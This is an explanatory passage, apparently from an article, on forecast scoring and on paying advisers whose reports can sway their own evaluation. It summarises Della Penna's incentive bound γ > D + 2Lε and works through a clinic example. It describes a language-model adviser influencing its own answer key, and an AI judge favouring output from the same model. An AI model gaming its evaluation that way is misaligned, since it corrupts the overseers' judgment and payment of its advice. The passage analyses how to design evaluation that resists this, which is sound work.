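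A forecast can still be correct when it influences policy. A forecast of many COVID-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases and makes the forecast wrong. But a forecaster who predicts many cases without distancing and few with it can be right whatever the government does. The theorem is about whether an ordinary score gives the forecaster a reason to make that conditional forecast.

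### Keeping advisers away from their own answer key

Scoring becomes still less reliable if the adviser can influence the answer key as well as the decision. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers organisations that use language models to read advice, choose a plan and decide how much to pay the adviser. A persuasive report could then affect both the choice of plan and the later judgment of the advice. Della Penna proposes letting the report influence the decision but basing the evaluation on something else, such as hidden tests, later audits or other people's reports.

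Della Penna also calculates how much influence an honest payment scheme can tolerate. Honesty remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the adviser earns for an honest report than for a dishonest one when the key is independent, and D is the adviser's stake in the decision. L is how much the payment can vary with the evaluation, and ε is how far the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. Suppose the payment can vary by $100, the report can shift the evaluation by 10 percentage points, and the adviser gains $15 if the clinic chooses a particular plan. Then γ must be more than $35.

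If honesty is worth only $30, the clinic can fix the problem by doubling all its payments. This raises the value of honesty to $60, while the amount needed rises only to $55 because the adviser's stake stays at $15. But if the report can shift the evaluation by 20 points, no increase in payments is large enough, because the gain from influencing the evaluator grows faster than the reward for honesty. Using a separate AI judge may not remove that influence. Della Penna cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own, so a judge built on the same model as the adviser could favour the adviser's plans even without seeing who wrote them.
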